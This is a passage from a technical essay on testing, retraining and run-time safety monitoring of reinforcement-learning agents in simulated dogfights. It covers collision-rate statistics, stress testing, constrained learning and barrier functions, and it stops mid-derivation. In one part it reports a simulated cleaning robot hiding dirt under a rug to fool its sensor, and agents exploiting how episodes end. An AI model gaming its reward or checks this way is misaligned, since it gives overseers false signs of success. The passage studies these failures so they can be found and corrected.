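$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A run of 3,000 fights without a collision shows that the collision rate is below about 1 in 1,000 fights. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 fights without a collision. If each lasted the full 300 seconds allowed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, that would be 25,000 hours of simulated flight, which a hundred simulators running in real time would finish in about ten days.

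A single collision in 3,000 fights raises the limit to about 1 in 630, which weakens the claim considerably. If the designers then retrain the agent to remove the fault, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier clean fights came from a different policy.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a team can easily stop testing too early. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand, using about 300,000 episodes, and the typical finished agent still fell once in every 110,000 episodes. Even a test as long as the whole training run would have had about a 7 per cent chance of finding no falls, and most teams test for far less time than they train.

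By this standard, the 300 fights that Pope and colleagues flew with each agent could at best have shown a collision rate below 1 in 100. The actual limit is weaker because the fights were not independent. The 100 fights against each opponent came from 50 starting scenarios, flown once from each side. Repeating a scenario adds little information when the simulator has no noise, and none if both aircraft respond identically every time.

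The calculation also assumes that the test fights resemble the fights the agent will face later. Pope and colleagues tested against an early version of their agent and two shooter policies. The shooters were also components of the team's contest agent, whose training opponents included earlier versions of itself and individual control policies. The team chose the three test opponents because they resembled competitors' earlier agents. This was sensible preparation for a contest, but it is a weak test of safety.

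An agent that always breaks right at the end of a head-on pass is safe against copies of itself, since two aircraft that both turn to their own right move apart. When an opponent breaks left, both aircraft move to the same side and may collide. If one real opponent in twenty breaks left, and one in ten of those fights ends in a collision, the true collision rate is 1 in 200. But a tester who ran 300,000 fights against copies would find no collisions and report a rate below 1 in 100,000.

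More fights of the same kind can't correct this error, so the tester needs opponents that had no part in training, such as human pilots, scripted aircraft and agents from another team. At least one opponent needs to hold its course no matter what. Reporting violations separately for each opponent keeps the total from hiding a dangerous match-up.

Test results can also depend on the computer, so a collision rate measured on one machine may not hold on another. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by around one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. At fifty decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team reduced the problem by cutting the observations to six decimal places and the actions to two. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft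 Reinforcement Learning*, the test pilot Gregory Search (2025) describes teams in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moving from software simulation to simulation with hardware in the loop before they flew.

### A second learner that looks for failures

A tester can train a second program to cause rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely path to a failure. The second program learns to control disturbances such as wind, sensor errors or the manoeuvres of other aircraft, while the agent under test does not learn during the search.

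The tester first defines the failure, for example a separation under 500 feet. At each step, the learner chooses a disturbance $x$ in the current state $s$, and the simulator moves everything forward and returns the probability of that disturbance. The learner's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

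Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, so even an unsuccessful run earns more if it came close. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the learner scores highest by finding the most probable series of events that leads to a failure. For example, if it can cause a collision with either three freak gusts, each with a 1 in 100 chance, or five ordinary turns, each with a 1 in 5 chance, it learns to use the turns. Their joint probability is 1 in 3,125, for a log score of −8.0, compared with one in a million and −13.8 for the gusts.

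Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US aviation regulator supplied the prototypes as finished software. The testers could not see its internal state, so they had the learner choose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. The same series of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the learner could return to a promising point in an encounter and try different seeds from there.

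A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft found a near mid-air collision in 18, and a search of 100 encounters between three aircraft found 25. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. Some failures had a clear cause. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so the system's advice sent them back towards each other. In several of the three-aircraft cases, the system told all three to hold the same rate of climb. The development team already knew of that fault and was working on it.

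The searches began from positions likely to lead to trouble, and the learner then steered towards it, so the 18 per cent is not a collision rate. In nearly 6 million ordinary simulated encounters, a later ACAS X prototype had near mid-air collisions in fewer than 2 of every 10,000. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the learner may have missed a failure.

For a dogfighting agent, the second learner would most naturally fly the opponent. Its reward then needs a realistic estimate of how likely each manoeuvre is, because an opponent that tries to collide can often do so whatever the agent does. Lee and colleagues drew their two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of radar data covering all US airspace, and a tester of combat agents may have nothing comparable. Koren and colleagues list the need for accurate models as a limit of the method. They also warn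 that the search can settle on one kind of failure and miss a more likely one. A stronger learner may reduce that risk. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by the tree search used for ACAS X, and did so more efficiently.

Designers who have just changed a reward can use a variant of the method. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with its predecessor, and rewarded the learner for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only the older system did. Comparing a combat agent with its retrained successor in the same way would show whether the new reward had introduced a fault.

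Stress testing is worthwhile once counts from ordinary fights show no violations, but it isn't needed to find a common fault. Falco broke the separation rule so routinely in the AlphaDogfight final that a few logged fights would have been enough to find the problem.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

Agents fail much more often early in training, and Uesato and colleagues use those failures to help find failures in the finished agent. Their method records the starting conditions of each training episode, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed. A neural network learns from these records to predict the chance of failure. The tester then draws many possible starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk and repeats until the agent fails.

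The tester can also run risky starts more often than they normally occur and weight the failures to estimate how often the agent fails in normal fights. Each failure's weight is the normal probability of its start divided by the probability of that start in the test. Suppose a certain kind of start makes up 1 per cent of normal fights but half of the test fights. Each failure from that kind of start then has a weight of 0.02. If 100 test fights include 10 such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate is $10 \times 0.02 / 100$, or 1 in 500.

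Uesato and colleagues measured the savings on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall. The first two rows of the table give the median number of episodes needed to find one failure. The last two give the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
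| Find a failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two savings are medians across five separate agents, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the columns. The predictor cut the computing time of the search for a humanoid failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, though training it took another 70 minutes.

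The predictor also helped to choose between agents. In random testing of 50 humanoid agents, 36 never failed, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. Using the predictor quickly identified the weak agents and led to one more than three times as reliable as the agent random testing would have picked. A team like Heron's, which had to choose an entry from a league of 102 agents, could use such a method to rank them by collisions as well as wins.

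Both test tasks, however, involved failures that the agents were already learning to avoid. Training rewarded the car for making progress without crashing and the humanoid for standing without falling, so these agents failed because they had learned poorly. Unsafe behaviour that the reward does not cover may instead become more common as the agent improves.

The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. This may not have been true of Falco if, as Darcey believes, the head-on shot emerged only late in training. A predictor trained mostly on early agents would have learned to predict crashes into the ground, and testers using it would have tried low-altitude starts instead of head-on passes.

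The designers can record separation throughout training, even if no reward depends on it, so that the predictor has examples from agents both early and late in training. The tester can also run random tests alongside those chosen with the predictor, in case the predictor selects the wrong situations to test. Uesato and colleagues point out that this takes at most twice as long as random testing alone.

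Rerunning the starting conditions that caused failures during training is simpler but less reliable. It found no failures for one of the humanoid agents, although that agent still failed from other starting conditions.

### Explaining individual choices

The tests so far show what an agent does, and other methods try to show why. One of them splits the agent's expected reward into parts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes how this works for agents that learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The designer labels each part of the reward with a type $c$, such as damage to the enemy or damage to an ally. Since the rewards add up, the expected totals do too:

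$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

The tester can then draw one bar per type for each action and see which of them made the chosen action look best.

*Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2023) applied this to air combat, grouping the reward terms by meaning. It presents two cases in which experts and non-experts could use the bars to evaluate and debug an agent. A later paper by the same team, *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024), goes beyond single decisions. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the later paper identifies which type of reward dominates in each tactical region.

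The bars are most useful for spotting a penalty that is too light. In the earlier example, a head-on attack wins 80 per cent of fights and collides in 5 per cent. A collision penalty of 1 would appear as a bar of −0.05 beside a bar of 0.80 for winning, which shows that the penalty hardly affects the decision. The collision bar is still an estimate, and it may be badly wrong if the agent rarely collided in training.

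A term missing from the reward function has no bar. Lockheed Martin's aggressive shooter would have four bars, none of them for collisions. During a head-on pass, those four bars might fully explain the agent's choice without showing that a collision was a third of a second away. A reviewer with a list of hazards could notice that the collision bar was missing, but would notice the gap sooner by reading the reward function.

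A tester could work around this by training another estimate to predict how many separation violations will follow each action. If this estimate does not influence the policy, it adds a bar for a hazard that the reward leaves out, though someone still has to think of the hazard first.

Counterfactual explanations compare the action an agent chose with one it didn't take. In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, the designers replaced their agent's actions with alternatives and averaged the reward over 1,000 episodes for each combination. When the agent had chosen to shoot, shooting earned more than any alternative, and the designers concluded that it was the best action in those situations. But they judged this by the training reward, which has no term for a collision between aircraft, so a shot that led to a collision could still rank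 as the best action.

Reporting other outcomes alongside the reward would make the comparison far more informative. In the head-on pass calculated earlier, turning away at 800 feet deals more damage than turning away at 1,250 feet, but it also leaves a smaller miss distance, which a comparison of damage alone would omit.

Saliency maps mark the inputs that most affect a decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines them with reward decomposition and an analysis of flight paths to examine how an agent's priorities shift and whether it keeps to its safety constraints. In a dogfight, a saliency map would probably mark the distance to the opponent, but it could not show whether distance matters because of the risk of collision or because damage rises at close range. For an agent trained on gun damage alone, distance would matter only because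 of the damage.

Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, adapted several explanation methods to simulated fights between teams. They argue that the lack of explanations holds back the use of trained agents in sensitive military settings. That may be true, but a convincing explanation can lead people to trust an agent more than they should if it covers only the outcomes in the reward.

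### Pilots watching playbacks

Experienced pilots can notice hazards that nobody listed in advance, which none of the automatic methods can do. Pope and colleagues had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch "a few playbacks" of each control policy, and the team adjusted the rewards until it was satisfied. Janes, a defence publication, reported in August 2020 that Heron Systems also studied Falco's flight patterns, using the flight-analysis tool TacView, and held debriefs with a subcontractor to identify performance problems.

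Both teams' agents kept making head-on attacks after review. Lockheed Martin's designers wanted these attacks, and Heron's agent was winning fights with them, so neither team had a reason to treat them as a performance problem. Reviewers looking for ways to win more often may approve of a dangerous pass. They would probably flag different behaviour if asked to mark anything that would get a student pilot grounded.

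Reviewers who watch only a few playbacks are also likely to miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in 10 per cent of its fights, a reviewer who watches five random ones has a 41 per cent chance of seeing it. If it happens in 1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. Reviewers can improve these odds by using the flight records to find the fights with the closest passes, lowest altitudes, longest draws and quickest defeats. They should still include some random fights, because a hazard that nobody measured won't stand out in the records.

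### Matching the methods to the gaps

The table compares how well each method finds the four kinds of gap: an outcome the simulator can't produce, an outcome the reward omits, an outcome it penalises too lightly, and a termination condition that rewards the agent for ending the episode early.

| Method | Simulator can't produce it | Reward omits it | Penalty too light | Ending pays the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
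| Win rate, Elo rating, total reward | No | No | No | Sometimes, as unexplained draws or short fights |
| Logs replayed against rules | Sometimes; positions can show two aircraft overlapping | Yes, if a rule covers it | Yes, unless it is rare | Yes, if the log includes the time and cause of each ending |
| Adaptive stress testing | Only if the tester can define it from the simulated positions | Yes, if the tester defines it as a failure | Yes, including rare cases | Yes, if the tester defines that ending as a failure |
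| Failure prediction (Uesato and colleagues) | Only if the tester can define it from the simulated positions | Only if training records include it and earlier agents did it too | Yes, if earlier agents failed in related ways | Yes, under the same condition |
| Reward decomposition | No | No, unless the tester adds an estimate for it | Yes, its best use | Often, when the penalties avoided outweigh the cost of ending |
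| Counterfactual comparison | No | Only if it reports outcomes outside the reward | Yes | Yes, if it compares ending the fight with continuing |
| Pilots watching playbacks | Often, for instance when aircraft fly through each other | Yes, if it is common or the logs pick it out | Yes, under the same condition | Often, when an agent crashes or leaves for no tactical reason |

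## Correcting the behaviour by retraining

Suppose the flight records show that an agent passes within 100 feet of its opponent in one fight out of ten. The designers can add a penalty to the reward, change how training fights start and end, or limit the rate of close passes. They can also ask pilots to judge the agent's flying and learn the missing preference from their answers. All of these options require retraining the agent, which can introduce faults that the old agent did not have. Heron's team largely solved its hard-deck problem during the AlphaDogfight Trials but has not said which correction it used.

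### Adding a penalty

Adding a penalty is the quickest correction, because it takes one line in the reward function and works with any learning algorithm. But its size is hard to choose, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and even a penalty that corrects the behaviour can have side effects.

Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a small winged drone to intercept other drones. Such an aircraft stalls if its wing meets the air at too steep an angle. At first the designers ended the episode whenever the angle passed 25 degrees, but many episodes ended this way and the agent did not learn to avoid stalling. One likely reason is that an early ending deters only an agent that expects to gain from the rest of the flight, and a beginner expects little. The designers couldn't penalise the angle as such, because a wing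 needs some angle to produce lift. They added a penalty that starts at a warning angle. If $x$ is the fraction of the way from the warning angle to the maximum, the penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-3x}-1}{e^{-3}-1}.$$

The penalty reaches 82 per cent of its full value halfway to the maximum, so it strongly discourages the agent from crossing the warning angle but discourages it much less from going further. In the simulated flight that the paper describes in detail, the agent stayed below the 10-degree warning angle.

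However, this agent swung its rudder back and forth aggressively, making its nose oscillate from side to side. Earlier agents, trained with a milder angle penalty, had done the same with the elevator. Pitching changes the angle that the penalty measures, while yawing mostly does not, so the stricter penalty may have shifted the oscillation to yaw, where it was penalised less. This is only a plausible guess, because the team trained more than 120 policies and did not test this change separately.

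A penalty can also remove a trick without teaching the agent the task. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) gave a simulated robot 40 steps to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but rewarded it for how many cells looked clean to a sensor. The robot covered two pieces with a rug and delivered none. Osei then deducted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt or ended the episode still carrying some. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces. According to Osei's totals, it was also still carrying a third piece when the episode ended, despite the penalty.

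The penalty did not achieve this alone. Osei also recorded 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning and drew half of every training batch from them. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's real performance fell back towards that of the uncorrected robot. A dogfighting agent that has to give up its head-on attack may need similar help, because getting behind an opponent takes a long series of correct decisions, which an agent is much less likely to discover by chance than a straight approach.

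### Changing how fights start and end

If a collision ends the episode, the agent loses any reward it could still have earned, so the designers don't have to choose a separate penalty. An agent early in training may learn very little from this, as the stalling drone showed. Ending the episode can also encourage collisions if the final scores are wrong. Greco's thesis on dogfighting agents, *ACE*, describes two rewards for simulated F-16s. One gives both aircraft 0 when both crash, but deducts points from an aircraft that the opponent shoots down. If a mid-air collision counted as a crash for each aircraft, this would create the incentive to ram described earlier. Greco trained the main dogfighting agents on the other reward, which penalises each aircraft for its own destruction, but chose it because agents learned better from it, not to prevent ramming.

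Designers can also start more training fights just before the hazard, for instance two seconds before a head-on pass. The agent then faces this situation thousands of times instead of only by chance. This helps only if the reward already penalises collisions; otherwise, the extra practice makes the agent better at attacking head-on.

Training from chosen starting states also distorts the measured collision rate, so the designers have to weight each state by how often it occurs in normal fights, as in the tests described earlier.

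### Putting a limit on the collision rate

Constrained reinforcement learning measures collisions separately from the reward. The designers define a cost, here 1 for a fight that ends in a collision and 0 for any other fight, and choose a limit $d$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost. With a limit of 0.01, the agent should win as often as it can while colliding in no more than 1 fight in 100 on average.

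The usual method turns this into an ordinary reward with an adjustable penalty $\lambda$, called the multiplier:

$$L = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d).$$

The agent trains for a while to increase $L$. The algorithm then measures the collision rate and changes the multiplier, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr).$$

The multiplier rises while the collision rate is above the limit and falls while it is below.

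In the earlier example, the head-on attack (80 per cent wins, 5 per cent collisions) scores higher than the attack from behind (70 per cent wins, 0.1 per cent collisions) until the penalty for a collision reaches about 2.04. Here the limit is 1 per cent, the step size is 50 and the first multiplier is 1, and we assume that the agent always learns whichever attack scores higher.

| Update | Multiplier before | Attack the agent learns | Collision rate | Change | Multiplier after |
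|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Head-on | 5% | 50 × (0.05 − 0.01) = +2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | From behind | 0.1% | 50 × (0.001 − 0.01) = −0.45 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 2.55 | From behind | 0.1% | 50 × (0.001 − 0.01) = −0.45 | 2.10 |

A fourth update lowers the multiplier to 1.65, and the agent returns to attacking head-on. Real agents change more gradually, but *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) notes that multiplier methods can overshoot the limit and oscillate. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds that they don't guarantee strict compliance until training has converged. The survey describes an alternative, constrained policy optimization, which restricts every update so that the cost cannot rise by more than a small tolerance.

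Collisions during simulated training harm nobody, but it matters which version of the agent the designers keep. In the example, an agent saved after the training that follows the fourth update would collide in 5 per cent of its fights, even though the multiplier had been working as intended.

Over many updates, this agent attacks head-on about 18 per cent of the time, and its collision rate averages 1 per cent. This mixture of attacks is also the best solution to the problem as stated. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the best policy under a constraint may have to choose some actions at random. The agent wins 71.8 per cent of fights, compared with 70 per cent for one that attacks only from behind, so it uses its whole allowance of collisions to gain 1.8 percentage points.

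In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave researchers a standard test for such methods by introducing Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that measure progress and safety violations separately. Roy and colleagues cite their paper as one of several in which multiplier methods found good policies within the limits by the end of training.

### Why a limit is easier to state than a weight

A commander can decide whether one collision in 10,000 fights is acceptable, but hardly anyone can say whether the penalty for a collision should be 2 points or 200. The right penalty depends on win rates and collision rates, which change as the agent learns. Training adjusts the multiplier to find that penalty.

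Roy and colleagues, some of whom worked at the games company Ubisoft, measured how hard it is to find the weights by hand. Their simulated character had to reach a goal while following up to three rules: look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per rule, trained an agent for 3 million steps with each combination and tested it in 1,000 episodes. With only the marker rule, every weight produced an agent that followed it, and many also did the task well. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that followed the rules and did the task well, and with all three rules, none of the 343 did.

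They then stated the rules as limits on how often something happens and let the algorithm adjust the multipliers. The agents could follow any one of five rules and still reach the goal, but with all five they followed the rules and failed at the task entirely. They then added a sixth limit, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. Agents trained with this limit for 10 million steps met all the limits and did the task. They learned fastest when the multiplier for success could also increase the weight of the main reward, which gave them credit for partial progress. The comparison with hand-picked weights is somewhat uneven because these agents trained for longer, but the hand-picked weights had already failed with fewer rules.

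A limit that an agent cannot meet can ruin its training. For 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues trained an agent under a rule that it never touch the ground, then replaced the rule with one it could follow. The multiplier that weights the rule kept growing, the agent's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that the weights of the task and all the rules add up to 1 prevented this. A limit of zero collisions could cause the same problem in a combat agent whose opponent rams it on purpose.

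Designers should also set the limit on collisions per fight rather than per time step. Roy and colleagues measure the share of time steps in which something happens, which suits a rule about looking at a marker, but a collision that ends the fight takes up only one step. At fifty steps a second, a one-minute fight has 3,000 steps, so an agent that collided in every fight would still stay far below a limit of 1 per cent of steps.

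### Collisions within the limit

A limit of 1 per cent on the average collision rate allows 10 collisions in 1,000 fights, whatever situations they occur in. In the earlier example, more than nine in ten collisions happen during head-on attacks, where the rate is still 5 per cent. An opponent that could lure the agent into a head-on attack every time would raise the overall rate to 5 per cent.

*ReSwitch* (2026), a paper on high-speed drone pursuit, makes a similar objection. An agent that meets a limit on expected cost may still choose an aggressive move in a situation it can hardly recover from, as long as the average cost stays within the limit. The paper proposes a separate recovery policy that takes over when danger rises, which is one of the safeguards outside the learned policy.

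Other methods change the limit itself. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state $s$, so that many harmless chases cannot make up for a dangerous pass. The quadrotor paper limits a measure that gives most weight to the worst moments of a flight. *MSMAR-RL* (2025) claims to guarantee zero violations for drones in high-speed pursuit, though such a guarantee depends on its assumptions about how the aircraft and the opponent move.

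Osei proposes capping the number of penalised events in each episode. In the cleaning task, the number of cells the robot makes look clean equals the number of pieces it delivers plus the number of penalised events. If the program ends the episode or blocks the forbidden action after $K$ such events, the true result can never fall more than $K$ below the sensor's. Osei proves this but did not train an agent with the cap. The cap also transfers poorly to collisions. A program can block a command to cover dirt, but an aircraft has no single command for colliding, and ending the fight after the first collision is too late. It would be more useful to cap an earlier event, such as being on course for a pass under 500 feet.

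### A crash limit in simulated dogfights

The four main single-agent algorithms in the air combat papers that Pierron and Lahire survey all maximise a reward without a separate limit. *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lu and Chen, 2025) trained dogfighting agents with such a limit. Once both agents had learned to evade, many fights ended in draws. Adjusting the rewards for kills and the penalties for crashes by hand did not reliably fix this, because small changes made the agent either crash too often or avoid engaging.

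Lu and Chen's method assigns a cost of 1 when an aircraft is lost accidentally, through a crash or overload, and limits the expected cost. The agent also learns a model of the simulator and trains partly on fights that the model predicts. They compared several limits during the first stage of training, against scripted opponents and partly trained agents. With a limit of 0, the agent became passive, won less and often drew. With moderate limits, it matched its opponents within 200 episodes, and its exchange rate, which compares kills with losses, was much better than that of an agent without a limit. They chose a limit of 0.2 for the rest of the training because it gave the best exchange rate and a satisfactory win rate.

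This is useful evidence that a limit can improve combat performance as well as safety. But a limit of 0.2 allows one accidental loss in five fights, which no air force would accept for a piloted aircraft. Lu and Chen chose this limit for its combat results, much as other designers choose a weight. Their regular tests were also small, at 30 fights each, and six crashes in 30 fights are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 10 to 37 per cent.

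The limit applies only to events that the cost counts. The paper does not mention mid-air collisions among the accidents, and its basic reward increases as the agent gets closer to its opponent. If the simulator lets two aircraft fly through each other, the limit does nothing to discourage near-collisions. The cost formula also discounts later crashes, by a factor of 0.998 per step in the experiments. At the simulator's five steps a second, a crash 69 seconds away counts as only half a crash, so the limit on the discounted cost is looser than a limit on the actual crash rate.

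### Learning the missing preference from people

Penalties and limits work only if someone knows what is missing. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer intended. It assumes that the designer probably chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the training environment. The probability of a written reward $w$, given an intended reward $w^*$, is

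$$P(w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta V}.$$

Here $V$ is how well the behaviour learned from the written reward scores under the intended reward. $\beta$ describes how carefully the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward. When several remain plausible, the agent can choose actions that are acceptable under all of them.

Suppose the written reward counts only wins, and the designer might have intended either that or a reward that also deducts 3 points for a close pass. Both start out equally likely. If close passes never occurred in the training simulator, the two rewards would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives no evidence about which one the designer intended. A cautious agent would then keep its distance when close passes became possible.

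The result is different if close passes were common in training. Suppose the agent trained only on wins scores 1 if close passes don't matter and −2 if they do, while a careful agent scores 0.7 either way. If $\beta = 1$ and the designer chose between these two rewards, the probability that close passes matter drops from 50 to about 10 per cent, because the method treats their omission from the reward as a sign that the designer didn't mind them.

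Inverse reward design would suit the debris problem in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where every episode ended at the kill and no agent could encounter debris. It would help much less with the head-on passes, which occurred during training and did not change Heron's mind about them.

Asking pilots is a more direct way to learn about such passes. In a common method, people watch pairs of short clips and say which they prefer. The program then fits a reward $R$ so that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

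$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

For example, pilots might compare a win that included a pass at 100 feet with a draw in which the aircraft stayed 600 feet apart. If nine out of ten prefer the draw, the program scores it 2.2 points higher than the win. The pilots' choices therefore imply a penalty without the pilots having to specify one.

*A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat* uses preferences to adjust the weights of frequent shaping rewards as the agent trains. It aims to make learning more efficient by resolving conflicts between those rewards and the rarer ones for the real result. The method is not designed to find outcomes that both kinds of reward omit.

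Learning from pilots would have its own weaknesses. The program can't learn about a hazard that none of the clips show, so the designers should include the closest passes from the flight records. Pilots might also prefer a clip because the flying looks smooth. Their answers may reflect the training rule on separation even when the designers want an agent for combat, so the instructions should make clear which situation the pilots are judging.

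### Side effects and how to retest for them

An agent can meet a safety limit by hardly fighting at all, as Lu and Chen's agent did with a limit of 0. Greco saw a related problem in a simpler task, where a simulated F-16 had to reach a fixed point. Crashes soon fell almost to zero, but then the share of flights that ran out of time rose sharply. In the final tests, the three algorithms reached the point in 28, 44 and 44 of 100 flights. After adding a penalty or limit, designers should therefore count draws, time-outs and fights in which the agent never reached a firing position. They should include some fights against an opponent that flies straight and level, because a capable agent has no good reason to avoid such an opponent.

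Other agents follow the rule but leave no margin. If passes under 500 feet carry a penalty and closer attacks do more damage, the reward favours passing at just over 500 feet. If the agent aims for 520 feet, and wind, delays and sensor errors shift the actual distance with a standard deviation of 30 feet, about one pass in four would break the rule. Reducing this to 1 in 100 would require aiming for 570 feet. Counting violations in a simulator without these disturbances would not reveal the problem. The retest should record the full range of passing distances and repeat the fights with realistic disturbances.

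A correction can also move a fault elsewhere, as may have happened when the interceptor's oscillation shifted from its elevator to its rudder. Checking only the angle of the wing would have suggested that the correction had fully worked. The designers should check for every hazard on the list again and compare every quantity in the flight records before and after the change, including control movements that no rule covers. They can then use the side-by-side stress test described earlier to search for situations in which only the new agent fails.

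Safer flying may reduce combat performance. In the example with two attacks, a collision limit of 1 per cent lowers the win rate from 80 to about 72 per cent. With 300 test fights for each agent, that difference is only a little more than twice its standard error, so detecting smaller losses takes many more fights. The designers must also score both agents by the same rules. If the old agent's record includes wins that would have ended in a collision or in the opponent's wreckage, they should rescore those fights before comparing the agents. Otherwise they may reject a correction because it removed wins that should not have counted.

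Fights against copies of itself can hide the new agent's collisions, just as they could hide the old agent's. The designers should also test the new agent against the old one, which will still fly straight at it.

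## Safety limits outside the learned policy

Retraining can make an agent less likely to collide, but if it still collides in 1 fight in 100, nothing in its policy prevents those collisions. Run-time assurance adds a separate safety system between the policy and the flight controls. It checks every command and replaces those that would break a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the safety system works the same way for a neural network as for a human pilot, because its checks don't depend on how a command was produced.

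### Checking one command

The designers first write each limit as a condition on the aircraft's state, such as being at least 500 feet from any other aircraft. The safe set contains only the states from which the aircraft can still stay within the limit, because an aircraft can meet the condition now and be unable to avoid breaking it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

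Writing down the whole safe set for two manoeuvring fighters is very hard. Many safety systems avoid this by testing one state at a time with a backup manoeuvre that the designers chose and verified in advance. The monitor predicts where the agent's command would put the aircraft one step later, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. If the simulated flight stays within the limit and ends somewhere the aircraft can remain safely, such as a clear circling path, the command goes through. If not, the aircraft starts the backup manoeuvre immediately. It still has time because the previous check showed that the manoeuvre would work from the current state.

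Suppose two F-16s close head-on at 1,500 feet per second, or 30 feet per step at fifty steps a second. The backup manoeuvre is an immediate level turn at 9 g, assuming the opponent flies straight. When the aircraft are 2,830 feet apart, the agent commands straight flight. The safety system allows this because one more step would bring them to 2,800 feet, where the turn would still gain 505 feet of sideways distance. At 2,800 feet, another step would leave room to gain only 494 feet, so the safety system rejects the command and starts the turn.

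### The barrier condition in a head-on pass

A sudden switch to the backup manoeuvre is not the only option. The safety system can instead change the agent's command by the smallest amount that keeps it safe, which requires a rule for telling safe commands from unsafe ones. A control barrier function $h(x)$ provides one. It is a number that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it, and in its simplest form the rule is

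$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the aircraft is in state $x$ and carries out command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designers choose. The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly when the aircraft is far from the limit and prevents it from falling when the aircraft is at the limit.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that the command must directly affect the rate of change of $h$, so $h$ can't simply be the distance between the aircraft minus 500 feet. In the head-on pass, that value falls by 1,500 feet every second whatever the agent commands, because a turn changes the aircraft's velocity first and the distance only afterwards. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the rule would first fail at a distance of 2,000 feet, and no command could satisfy it from then on.

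A better choice is the sideways distance the aircraft would have when they draw level if the agent turned as hard as it could from now on, minus 500 feet. Let $y$ be the present sideways distance, $v$ the sideways speed, $\tau$ the time until the aircraft draw level and $A$ the greatest sideways acceleration, which is 290 feet per second squared at 9 g. Then

$$h = y + v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}A\tau^2 - 500.$$

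Suppose the agent commands a sideways acceleration $u$. The time left shrinks by one second per second, the terms in $v$ cancel, and $\dot h = -(A-u)\tau$. A full turn therefore preserves the margin, and anything gentler uses some of it up. Putting this into the rule gives the least turn the safety system will accept:

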